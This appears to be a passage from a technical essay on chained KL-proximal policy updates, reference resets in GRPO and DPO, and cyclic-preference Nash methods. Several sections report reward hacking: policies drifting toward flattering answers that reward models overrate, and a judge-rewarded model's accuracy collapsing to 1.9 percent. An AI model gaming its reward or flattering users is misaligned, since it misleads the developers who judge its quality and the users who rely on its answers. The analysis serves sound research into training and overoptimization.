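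An exact KL-proximal step meets this kind of limit automatically, because it changes no log-probability by more than R/β when rewards lie in a range of width R. Other training methods have difficulty enforcing the limit, since it applies to every possible response, including those that are never sampled. The log-ratio of a complete response is also the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so guaranteeing a limit of 0.14 for a 1,000-token response would require keeping each token's probability within about 0.014 percent of its old value. The limit also slows the learning of rare but useful responses. Raising a response's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 takes 33 steps with c = 0.14, while a limit of 0.01 nats on KL divergence allows it in one.

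Privacy research offers something in between. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a program's output. If k people's data change, one can replace them one at a time, which gives a chain of k + 1 distributions with a limit on each link. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, asked how far apart the ends of such a chain can be. They measure each link with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α above 1:

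D_α(p‖q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence D_α(p‖q) becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio p(y)/q(y), so higher orders give more weight to responses whose probability has risen sharply. If each step in a chain of k steps satisfies D_α ≤ ρα for every α above 1, then the first and last distributions satisfy D_α ≤ k²ρα, and the KL divergence between them is at most k²ρ. Gaussians of equal variance can reach this bound exactly, so the factor k² can't be improved.

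Unlike the square rule for Gaussians, this is a guarantee for distributions of any shape and for chains of any length. Its proof rests on an inequality that lets one link borrow from a higher order of the next. In the simplest case, with two steps and α approaching 1, it says

KL(π_2‖π_0) ≤ 2 KL(π_2‖π_1) + D_2(π_1‖π_0)

The second step is measured by its KL divergence, but the first is measured by its Rényi divergence of order 2 (D_2). In the table with the rare response, the first step has a KL divergence of 0.010 nats and a D_2 of about 977. The limit on KL allowed a step that a limit on D_2 would have ruled out.

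An earlier paper by Dwork and Rothblum, also titled *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), shows more directly how the tails matter. It assumes that the tails of each step's log-ratio are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. The divergence over two steps is then at most the sum of their KL divergences, ε_1 + ε_2, plus τ_1τ_2 and some smaller terms. When the log-ratios are Gaussian, τ² is twice the step's KL divergence, so the extra term is 2√(ε_1ε_2), as Xiao and colleagues found.

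These bounds are also hard to enforce. Privacy engineers guarantee them by adding Gaussian noise of a known size to the output. Someone training a language model would have to estimate high-order averages of probability ratios from samples, and rare responses with very large ratios dominate those averages. In the first step of the table, the response that matters has probability 0.00001 under the new policy. A batch of 1,000 samples misses it 99 percent of the time, and when it does, estimates of any order come out near zero.

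If the aim is to keep the final policy near the base policy, measuring total drift directly takes less compute than any of these limits. The estimate is the average of log(π_T/π_0) over responses sampled from π_T, which requires keeping a copy of the base model and running it once on each response. This estimate can also miss drift concentrated in a rare response. For π_2 in the table, about one in four batches of 1,000 responses would contain no example of the rare response and would show almost no drift, while each example in a batch raises the estimate by about 1 nat. In the three-response chain, nearly every response shows the change, so a few hundred samples are enough to distinguish 4.22 nats from 0.455.

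## When the reward changes between steps

A KL-proximal step multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) even if the previous step used a different reward function. If step t uses the reward r_t, the policy after T steps is

π_T ∝ π_0 exp( (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1})/β )

T chained steps with coefficient β give the same policy as a single step from π_0 with coefficient β/T, if the single step's reward is the average of r_0 to r_{T−1}. If that average converges as T grows, the chain approaches a policy that is greedy for the limit. Whether the average converges, and to what, depends on why the reward changes.

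### Tasks with several states

When one action leads to further choices, its worth depends on what the policy does next. The action value Q_t(s, a) is the expected return, again discounted by γ, from taking action a in state s and following π_t afterwards. Policy mirror descent uses it as the reward in each state:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp( Q_t(s, a)/β )

Neu and colleagues wrote the same update with advantages, which differ from Q_t only by a constant in each state. The exponent now sums T different functions, and the early ones can be badly misleading.

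Suppose a policy can stop and get a reward of 0.5, or continue and then choose between a good answer with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The base policy continues half the time, and when it does, it gives the good answer 10 percent of the time. There is no discounting, and β = 1.

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
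| Probability of continuing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Expected reward | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

For three steps the chain moves away from continuing, the better choice, because continuing is worth less than 0.5 until the second decision improves. A single step with coefficient 0.1 and the initial values Q_0 would leave the probability of continuing at 2 percent, so it would not match the ten-step chain.

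The chain still recovers, and the reason is general. In every state, a step raises the average of Q_t under the policy, or leaves it unchanged. The performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002) turns these local gains into a gain in return. If V_t(s) is the expected return from state s under π_t, then

V_{t+1}(s) − V_t(s) = (1/(1 − γ)) · average of Σ_a ( π_{t+1}(a|s′) − π_t(a|s′) ) Q_t(s′, a)

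where the average runs over the states s′ that π_{t+1} visits from s, with later visits discounted. No term is negative, so the return never falls from any starting state. The action values never fall either, and because they are bounded they converge to some limit Q_∞. The average of all the Q_t converges to the same limit, and in each state the policy ends up choosing only actions with the highest Q_∞. A policy that is greedy for its own action values satisfies Bellman's condition for optimality, so no other policy earns a higher return. In the example, the first three steps lower the log-odds of continuing by 0.72 in total, while each late step raises them by almost 0.5.

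The argument requires exact action values in every state, including states the current policy rarely visits, and a base policy that gives every action nonzero probability.

Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a rate for this update, which reinforcement learning researchers know as the natural policy gradient. With rewards between 0 and 1, it comes within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states and actions there are. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the result to other penalties and gave a bound that shows where the steps go:

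shortfall in return after T steps ≤ ( βD/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)² ) / (T + 1)

Here D is the KL divergence of an optimal policy from π_0, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. The βD term corresponds to the single-prompt bound, with D in place of log(1/p_0). The other term does not shrink with β because, however large the steps are, improvements to later decisions can't influence earlier ones until the next step recomputes the action values.

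For γ = 0.99 the return can be as high as 100, and Agarwal and colleagues' formula gives 20,000 steps to come within 1 of the best return. Xiao also proved that the chain converges exponentially if β shrinks by a factor of γ at every step. Reaching the same accuracy then takes about 530 steps, provided the starting states follow the long-run distribution of the optimal policy. Lan (2021) had earlier obtained an exponential rate by combining growing steps with an extra penalty that shrinks to zero.

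These results concern the return, and with ties the return can converge while the policy keeps moving among equally good actions. The ratio between the probabilities of two tied actions changes whenever their current values Q_t differ, so it settles only if those differences add up to a finite amount. A shortfall in return that shrinks like 1/T does not guarantee this, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In their July 2026 paper, Li and Wei show that the shortfall eventually shrinks exponentially, so the policy converges for any constant β and every tied optimal action keeps a positive probability. Lin and Zhang (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent*, had already bounded how fast suboptimal actions disappear. Once the error in the action values is smaller than the gap Δ between the best and next-best action, each step increases the log-ratio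 of their probabilities by at least Δ minus the error, divided by β.

With one prompt, the limit was the base policy conditioned on the best responses for any β, but with several states, β affects how the limit divides probability among ties. Suppose stopping in the example also earns 1, the same as continuing to the good answer. Continuing earns less on average until the second decision improves, so it loses probability that it never regains. Its final probability is 6 percent with β = 1 and 8.7 percent with β = 10. As β grows and the steps get smaller, it approaches 1/11, or 9.1 percent, which is continuing's share of the base policy's optimal outcomes.

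The same difference arises within a single language model response, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If the optimizer treats the whole response as one choice, exponents add exactly and tied responses keep their base proportions. If it updates each token with Q_t, both properties hold only in the limit of small steps. In both cases the chain ends at an optimal policy, which is greedy in every state for its own action values.

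*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the environment vary as well. An agent learns from a fixed dataset, which leaves several models of the environment plausible. Its worst-case return is its return under the least favorable of these models. Each iteration maximizes the worst-case return minus a KL penalty measured from the previous policy, then resets the reference to the new policy. The least favorable model can change between iterations, but the worst-case return never falls, for the same reason that expected reward never fell with a single prompt. Lin and colleagues prove that the chain converges to the policy with the best unpenalized worst-case return, if the starting policy gives every action some probability. The resets again remove the penalty's effect on the final policy, but that policy still accounts for the worst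 case because the objective does.

### Reward models retrained in each round

Developers who collect new comparisons from the latest policy often retrain the reward model before the next round. If the reference is reset to the latest policy each round, the new policy depends on the sum of all the reward models so far, whereas with a fixed reference it would depend only on the latest one.

Averaging across steps can be an advantage when each estimate contains errors. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) studies this in approximate value iteration, where an algorithm estimates action values again at every iteration. The paper shows that a KL penalty measured from the previous policy makes the algorithm act on the average of all its estimates so far. Its performance bound therefore depends on the average error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The bound also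 grows linearly with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), instead of quadratically.

To apply this to reward models, write each one as r_t = r + e_t, where r is the true reward and e_t the error in round t. The exponent is then

( T r(y) + e_0(y) + … + e_{T−1}(y) )/β

Over T rounds, the total true reward grows in proportion to T. If the errors are independent and average zero, their sum typically grows only like √T, so the true reward eventually dominates. But if the error is the same e(y) in every round, the errors sum to T e(y), which grows as fast as the total true reward.

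Suppose an honest answer deserves a reward 0.5 higher than a flattering one, the base policy gives them equally often, and β = 1. In one project, the estimate of this reward difference has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 in each round. In another, every reward model overrates the flattering answer by 0.6.

| Rounds | True reward's contribution to the log-odds | Standard deviation of summed independent errors | Chance that independent errors put flattery ahead | Contribution of the repeated error |
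|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 40% | −0.6 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 16% | −9.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.6% | −60 |

The reward models in the first project are much noisier than those in the second, but after 100 rounds the honest answer almost certainly leads. In the second project, the honest answer falls to 47 percent after one round, 17 percent after 16 and less than 0.01 percent after 100. If the repeated error were 0.4, the honest answer would still score higher, and the error would only slow the chain by a factor of five.

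Errors take more rounds to average out when there are more responses to choose from. The largest of a million independent errors is nearly five standard deviations above zero, so a chain that moves toward the highest total score is likely to reach a response whose score was too high in many rounds. If the errors in each round have a standard deviation of 1, the largest average error among a million responses is still about 0.5 after 100 rounds, enough to cancel the honest answer's advantage.

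New samples and labels remove errors that come from a small dataset, but not a taste for flattery that the annotators share or a preference for long answers that the labeling instructions encourage. Those errors recur in every round, so averaging over the rounds doesn't reduce them.

The chain also retains errors that developers have already fixed. Suppose the reward model scores the flattering answer 1.5 above the honest one for ten rounds, and the developers then correct it so that the honest answer scores 0.5 higher. The first ten rounds have shifted the log-odds by 15, so the chain needs another 30 rounds to restore the base proportions. With a fixed reference, the first policy trained on the corrected model would give the honest answer 62 percent of the time.

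The developers might never make the correction, because after those ten rounds the policy gives the honest answer about once in 3.3 million samples, and comparisons between its own responses would almost never include it. Retraining on the latest policy's output helps most when the policy still produces the responses that would expose the error. In all these cases, the chain approaches the greedy policy for the long-run average of the reward models, which equals the true reward plus whatever part of the error doesn't average out.

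### Preferences that form a cycle

Retraining can change the reward even if annotators supply unlimited data and never change their minds. Munos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a fitted reward reflects how a response compares with the alternatives in the training data, so it depends on the policy that generated them. This dependence disappears if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but that model can't represent a cycle in which most people prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.

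Munos and colleagues give an example with three almost equally large groups of annotators who have different tastes. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward always gives the same response, but a tiny change in the size of one group can make the policy always give a different one.

Several researchers therefore drop the reward and work with P(y ≻ π), the probability that annotators prefer response y to a response drawn from the policy π. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. If one response beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium is to give that response every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a single best response, the equilibrium is the greedy policy. In rock-paper-scissors, where no move beats both of the others, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

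The obvious chain scores each response against the latest policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_t)/β )

In rock-paper-scissors with ties counted as half a win and β = 0.5, one such chain runs as follows:

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Average of steps 0 to 13 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

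Rock is common at first, so paper scores well, then scissors, then rock again. Each favorite is more dominant than the last, but each move's average share over the cycle is fairly close to a third.

The policy moves outward at every step. Let u be the equilibrium. Every policy wins exactly half the time against u, so the formula used earlier for iterated DPO gives

KL(u‖π_{t+1}) − KL(u‖π_t) = log Z_t − 1/(2β)

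Z_t is the average of exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/β) under π_t, and the average exponent is 1/(2β) because a policy wins against itself half the time. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only at the equilibrium. In the example, KL(u‖π_t) rises from 0.06 to 0.76 nats in 14 steps.

The time average behaves better because no probability can exceed 1. Let π̄ be the average of π_0 to π_{T−1}. The sum of the scores of y over the chain is T P(y ≻ π̄), so a response that kept beating π̄ by a wide margin would accumulate an impossibly large exponent. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, log Z_t is at most 1/(2β) + 1/(8β²), and therefore

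P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ β log(1/π_0(y))/T + 1/(8β)

For a fixed β, the last term stays positive however long the chain runs. To shrink it toward zero, β has to grow with the planned number of steps T, roughly like √T. If the base policy plays every move at least 20 percent of the time, 100 steps with β ≈ 2.8 guarantee that no move beats the average policy more than 59 percent of the time.

SPPO is a language-model version of this chain. In each round, the latest policy competes against itself and then becomes the new reference. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, say the method provably approximates the equilibrium, but their Theorem 4.1 is about the average of the policies, not the last one. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every model and pick one at random for each response. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024),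 in *COMAL*, know of no one who has done this with language models.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, does have a guarantee for the last policy, but for a different game. It subtracts a penalty of τ per nat of divergence from a fixed policy, here π_0. Each step pulls π_t partway back toward π_0, and uses the result both as the reference and as the opponent. The pull stops the circling, much as He and colleagues' mixed penalty stopped a chain short of the greedy policy. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, their Theorem 1 bounds the last policy's distance from π_τ, the equilibrium of the penalized game:

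KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

The penalized equilibrium generally differs from the unpenalized one, and some policy may beat the penalized equilibrium more than half the time. A smaller τ brings the two equilibria closer but makes the bound shrink much more slowly. The bound falls below 0.1 nats after about 8,000 steps for τ = 0.1 and about 800,000 for τ = 0.01.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) extends this kind of game to several states. Annotators compare two complete conversations, and the algorithm estimates how each turn affects the chance of winning that comparison. Its last policy also converges to an equilibrium of a game that penalizes moving away from a fixed reference. According to Munos and colleagues, the method's speed depends on the smallest positive probability under the reference, which is tiny for long texts.

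COMAL moves the reference but resets it less often. Before each reset, it solves the whole penalized game, in which both players pay β per nat of divergence from π_t. The equilibrium of that game becomes π_{t+1} and satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/β )

The opponent is now the policy at the end of the step. For a fixed reward, mirror descent and the proximal point method took the same step, but here they differ, and COMAL uses the proximal point version. For any equilibrium π* of the original game, averaging the logarithm of this update under π* and under π_{t+1} gives

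KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)

because π* wins at least half the time against π_{t+1}. Every reset that changes the policy therefore brings it closer to the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.5, a small deviation from the equilibrium grows by about 15 percent per step in the simple chain and shrinks by about 13 percent per reset in COMAL.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a cycle of three responses, where each beats the next, with win rates of 90, 90 and 80 percent. The equilibrium gives the responses probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. SPPO and iterated IPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry preferences) circled it, while iterated DPO jumped between policies that each nearly always gave a single response. INPO, which like Nash-MD keeps a fixed reference, settled at a different point, and only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

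Solving each game takes many inner steps, and a weaker penalty requires more of them. Liu and colleagues prove that the distance to the penalized equilibrium shrinks exponentially. With the largest step size their theorem allows, their bound falls by a factor of ten every 6 inner steps for β = 1 and about every 230 for β = 0.1. If the developer resets after one inner step, COMAL becomes the chain that circles again.

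The convergence theorem also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting policy can produce. Each of those responses would then win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium. A language model can produce gibberish, which loses to almost anything, so real tasks violate the assumption. The inequality above doesn't depend on it, so exact COMAL still can't spiral away from an equilibrium that uses only responses the starting policy can produce.

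## What language-model experiments with reference resets show

Nvidia and DeepSeek have both reset the reference policy during long reinforcement-learning runs on reasoning problems so that the model could keep changing. Both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average, and subtracts a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

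### Resets in long reasoning runs

Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The engineers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, because the KL term tends to dominate the loss in long runs. *Scaling Up RL* describes eight consecutive runs and mentions three resets, one before the second run and two during the sixth and seventh. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

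The final model gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics, 14 on coding and 55 on logic puzzles. How much of this came from the resets is unclear, because between runs the engineers also added data, penalized responses that failed to end properly, doubled the number of samples per question and later doubled the maximum length. Some of the gain on logic puzzles came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The first reset comes closest to a controlled comparison. When the engineers extended the first run without a reset, its score on competitive-programming problems dropped sharply. When they used the same settings after a reset, validation scores kept rising. But the reset also cleared the optimizer, so its effect can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

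*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains a model to reason in a new language by gradually raising the share of that language in its reasoning. It resets the reference late in training, when the old one no longer fits the target. Removing both the reset and the KL penalty substantially reduced performance, so this experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the reset.

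Nvidia's coefficient was only 0.0001, which makes it odd that the KL term could dominate at all. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, moving all its probability to correct answers requires 6.9 nats, which would cost 0.0007 in reward. A KL term large enough to matter therefore means that the policy had moved much further than the reward required, or that the estimate of the KL divergence was inflated. Both are possible. GRPO usually estimates the divergence token by token, with the formula

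ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π

and π_ref is the reference policy. If a sampled token is 10,000 times likelier under the reference than under the current policy, it adds nearly 10,000 to the estimate. Even with β = 0.0001, that one token costs about as much as a correct answer earns. Nvidia did see unexpected spikes in the KL divergence when progress stalled.

DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps while training R1-Zero, a model that learned only from automatic checks of correctness and format (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). Training used β = 0.001 and ran for 10,400 steps. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. According to the paper's supplement, the policy can move far from its initial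 reference over thousands of steps, so the team updated the reference to balance exploration against stability.

### Why DeepSeek's effective coefficient is only nominal

R1-Zero's training consisted of 26 blocks of 400 training steps. If each block counts as one step of the exact chain, the effective coefficient is 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. But a single exact step with β = 0.001 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^1000, so the model would have solved nearly every problem within its reach by the end of the first block. It kept improving for thousands of training steps, so the pace of gradient descent limited its progress much more than the penalty did.

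The run also made only 1.6 passes through its questions, so the average question did not go through 26 steps of training. Most of the improvement on any one question must have come from training on others.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the reward. If the model solves a question 1 percent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer becomes about 10. At a success rate of 50 percent, the gap is 2. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their scores are zero and only the penalty pulls on the policy, moving it back toward the reference. A reset removes this pull for questions the model has already learned to solve.

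Finally, the penalty in GRPO's loss has a different gradient from the one in a KL-proximal step. The estimator's average under π is KL(π‖π_ref), as intended. But GRPO differentiates the estimator itself and leaves out the effect of the policy on which responses come up. The gradient for one response is (1 − ρ)∇log π, and its average under π is

−Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

so the optimizer is in effect penalizing the divergence in TRPO's direction. (With separate tokens, this holds at each position for the text the current policy has written so far.)

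The β/T rule fails for this penalty. In the coin example with β = 1, each exact step replaces the probability of the better response with its square root, so five steps raise it from 0.5 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98. One step from the fair coin with β = 1/5 reaches only 0.91. With the penalty KL(π‖π_t), the five steps and the single step would both end at 0.993. The chain with resets still approaches the greedy policy, but it moves farther than the β/T rule predicts.

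*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a version of the theorem that allows each round to miss its target. It assumes pass/fail rewards and a reference update after every round. The final policy's expected reward can then approach that of drawing K responses from the initial policy and keeping the best, apart from the fitting error. Longer runs need more accurate fits to keep the same bound, so extra resets don't automatically bring a real model closer to the limit.

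R1-Zero's word use offers a rough check on where such a run ends up. With a pass/fail reward, an exact chain can make a response at most 1/p_0 times as likely as it was under the base model, where p_0 is the base model's chance of solving the question. On a question that the base model solves 15.6 percent of the time, the average number of times any word appears can therefore grow at most 6.4-fold. DeepSeek found that words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became 5 to 7 times as frequent over training, which is close to the most that reweighting the base model's own answers could produce at this difficulty. Harder questions allow more growth, so the counts are compatible with the theorem, but they would also be compatible with a network that learned a general habit of checking its work.

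### Resets on a task with a known true reward

Nobody could isolate the effect of resets on true answer quality in the reasoning runs. Ackermann and colleagues did so with TL;DR, a task in which a model summarizes Reddit posts. They used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model to define the true reward, which they call "gold". This model labeled 278,496 pairs of summaries, and they trained a separate proxy reward model on those labels. They trained the policies using only the proxy, then used the gold model to measure how often the policies' summaries beat human-written ones.

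The policies came from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Before reinforcement learning, each went through supervised fine-tuning on the human summaries. The gold win rates, in percent, were:

| Policy | Fine-tuned only | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
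| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made essentially no difference for the fourth, the larger Qwen model. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the larger Pythia model trained with a fixed reference.

Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. According to the formula, five stages with β = 0.3 should match one run with β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues trained the small Pythia model both ways, with resets every 200 gradient steps in the staged run. They compared the runs after 1,200 steps, when the staged run's nominal coefficient was 0.05. The proxy rewards were similar, as the theorem predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed β they tried produced as high a gold reward.

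The β/i schedule described earlier, which keeps the original reference, did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. If stage i − 1 had ended exactly at its optimum, the gradients of the two methods' objectives in stage i would differ only in scale, which the Adam optimizer used in these experiments mostly ignores. Resets would then have made little difference, so their advantage is good evidence that the stages did not end exactly at their optima.

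The policy at the end of a stage matters because a reset makes it the new reference. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the new penalty then keeps the policy near a region where the previous stage found the proxy to be accurate. A penalty that still refers to π_0 contains no information about that region. Resets may also help with noise, because the new reference already contains the effect of earlier rewards. A run with a fixed reference has to keep estimating the reward's full effect from fresh samples as the penalty weakens.

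The difference in gold reward could also come partly from the runs having different optima. Ackermann and colleagues put the KL estimate from TRL, a widely used training library, directly into the loss, so their penalty probably has the reversed gradient described above. If so, the runs never had exactly the same optimum. Rerunning the experiment with the penalty inside the reward, where its gradient has the intended direction, would help settle this.

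### Flat maxima or easier optimization?

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the higher gold reward to the shape of the proxy. They argue that reward hacking often means climbing a narrow peak, where a small change in the response causes a large change in its score. For example, a judge has such a peak if it gives a wrong answer a high score because of odd formatting. If similar responses deserve similar rewards, large differences between their scores must be errors.

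They turn this into a bound. Call two responses a sharp pair if they are so similar that their true rewards can differ by at most d, yet their proxy scores differ by more than K, with K larger than d. Let P be the chance that two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly it predicts preferences, then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

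2 ( σ(K) − σ(d) )² P

With d = 0.5, K = 2 and P = 10 percent, this comes to 0.013 nats. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69 nats, so the guaranteed penalty for a sharp proxy is small by comparison.

Resets are linked to the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the network's weights. In a run with the small Pythia model, this gradient norm spiked at the start of each stage while the proxy reward climbed. After the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell, along with the proxy's loss on the policy's own summaries and the largest drop in reward from 32 random changes to the weights. The policy seemed to settle in a flatter region, and the next stage started from there. This is why Ackermann and colleagues keep training after the reward has stopped rising. With 1,500 gradient steps in total, longer stages meant fewer resets but gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence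 from the initial model.

Seeking flat maxima seems to help even without reference resets or a KL penalty. A direct test of this penalized only the gradient norm. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, this gave win rates of 18.5, 29.2 and 59.2 percent at the three model sizes, compared with 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 percent for a KL penalty.

It is less clear that this is why resets help. In a few single-seed runs on TL;DR with the small Pythia model, the gradient-norm penalty reached at most 58.4 percent, far below the 78.1 percent with resets and also below the 62.2 percent with an ordinary KL penalty. Those runs were meant to compare implementation details, so they may not show the method at its best. But Ackermann and colleagues also found that resets led to higher gold reward at the same proxy loss, so resets must do more than improve the proxy's average accuracy.

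The mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, a smooth proxy and a way to measure the distance between responses, none of which fits text well. And it covers only steep errors. A reward model that always prefers longer summaries has a broad, flat error, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a method that favors flatness could lead the policy straight to it.

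Huang and colleagues, by contrast, see resets as an aid to optimization. In one variant of their problem, REINFORCE loses the best response and stalls, but a method with a reset every 100 steps did not stall. Their theory predicts that resets reduce the number of gradient steps and even the number of sampling rounds.

This account fits the Nvidia and DeepSeek runs, which used mostly automatic checks and where the difficulty was to keep improving. It also fits the coefficients that Ackermann and colleagues considered for the small Pythia model, which were 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without. It does not fully explain the TL;DR result, because easier optimization should first raise the proxy reward, and the proxy rewards were about equal. It could still contribute. If a weakly penalized run loses many good summaries early and makes up the score with summaries that the proxy scores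 too highly, the two runs could end with the same proxy reward and different gold rewards. Nobody has tested this directly. A test could track, during both runs, how much probability the policy gives to a fixed set of summaries that the gold model scores highly.

### Where resets helped little or not at all

The advantage of resets largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the pairs and judged the results. At 0.5 billion parameters, resets scored 17.4 percent against 16.9 percent for a fixed KL penalty, but they trailed 27.1 to 27.6 at 1.5 billion and 49.2 to 52.8 at 3 billion.

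The result at 1.5 billion parameters depends on the seed. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, including the reward model, and resets lost by 2.8 points, lost by 0.5 and won by 3.9. They won in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. This is consistent with resets making the policy depend more on the proxy, but three repetitions are too few to establish it. The experiments also stopped early, running for no more than 500 gradient steps at two of the model sizes. The usual interval of 200 steps allows at most two resets in that time.

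The gains were also small for Trust Region DPO, the version of DPO with resets. On TL;DR it did slightly worse than DPO for both Pythia models and slightly better for both Qwen models, with no difference larger than 1.8 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed the method to fix a different problem, which is that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. Ackermann and colleagues guess that resets bring little here because DPO has no reward model, and therefore no sharp reward peaks to avoid. The data may also matter. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, and as noted earlier, β doesn't determine the step size when some responses win every comparison, so a reset doesn't necessarily add another full copy of the reward.

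### When the reward rises and quality falls

These results don't show whether the policy that the chain approaches is desirable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the classic study of this question, used a gold reward model in the same way. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. In the newer TL;DR experiments, Ackermann and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the initial model, and the run with resets outperformed every fixed β. KL divergence alone therefore doesn't determine how good a policy is.

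Runs with no penalty at all give a more direct view of the limit, since they maximize the same unregularized reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In one version a rule checked the answer, and in the other a small language model judged it. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
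|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

Dropping the penalty helped or made little difference when the rule supplied the reward, but when the judge did, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. The optimization was equally unrestrained in both cases, so the harm came from what the judge rewarded. These runs involved no resets and don't measure the effect of β/T, but they show what a chain may approach when its reward is easy to exploit.

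Even a sound rule did not prevent accuracy from falling on some questions. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Ackermann and colleagues grouped the questions by how well the model initially did on similar ones. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3 percent by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group rose by almost a percentage point. An exact chain can't lower the expected reward on any prompt, but a network shares its weights across prompts, so raising the reward on some can lower it on others.

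Simple checks can be wrong too. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* describes an earlier model that answered a Thai mathematics question in a mix of English and Chinese. An automatic language detector rated the response as almost certainly Thai.

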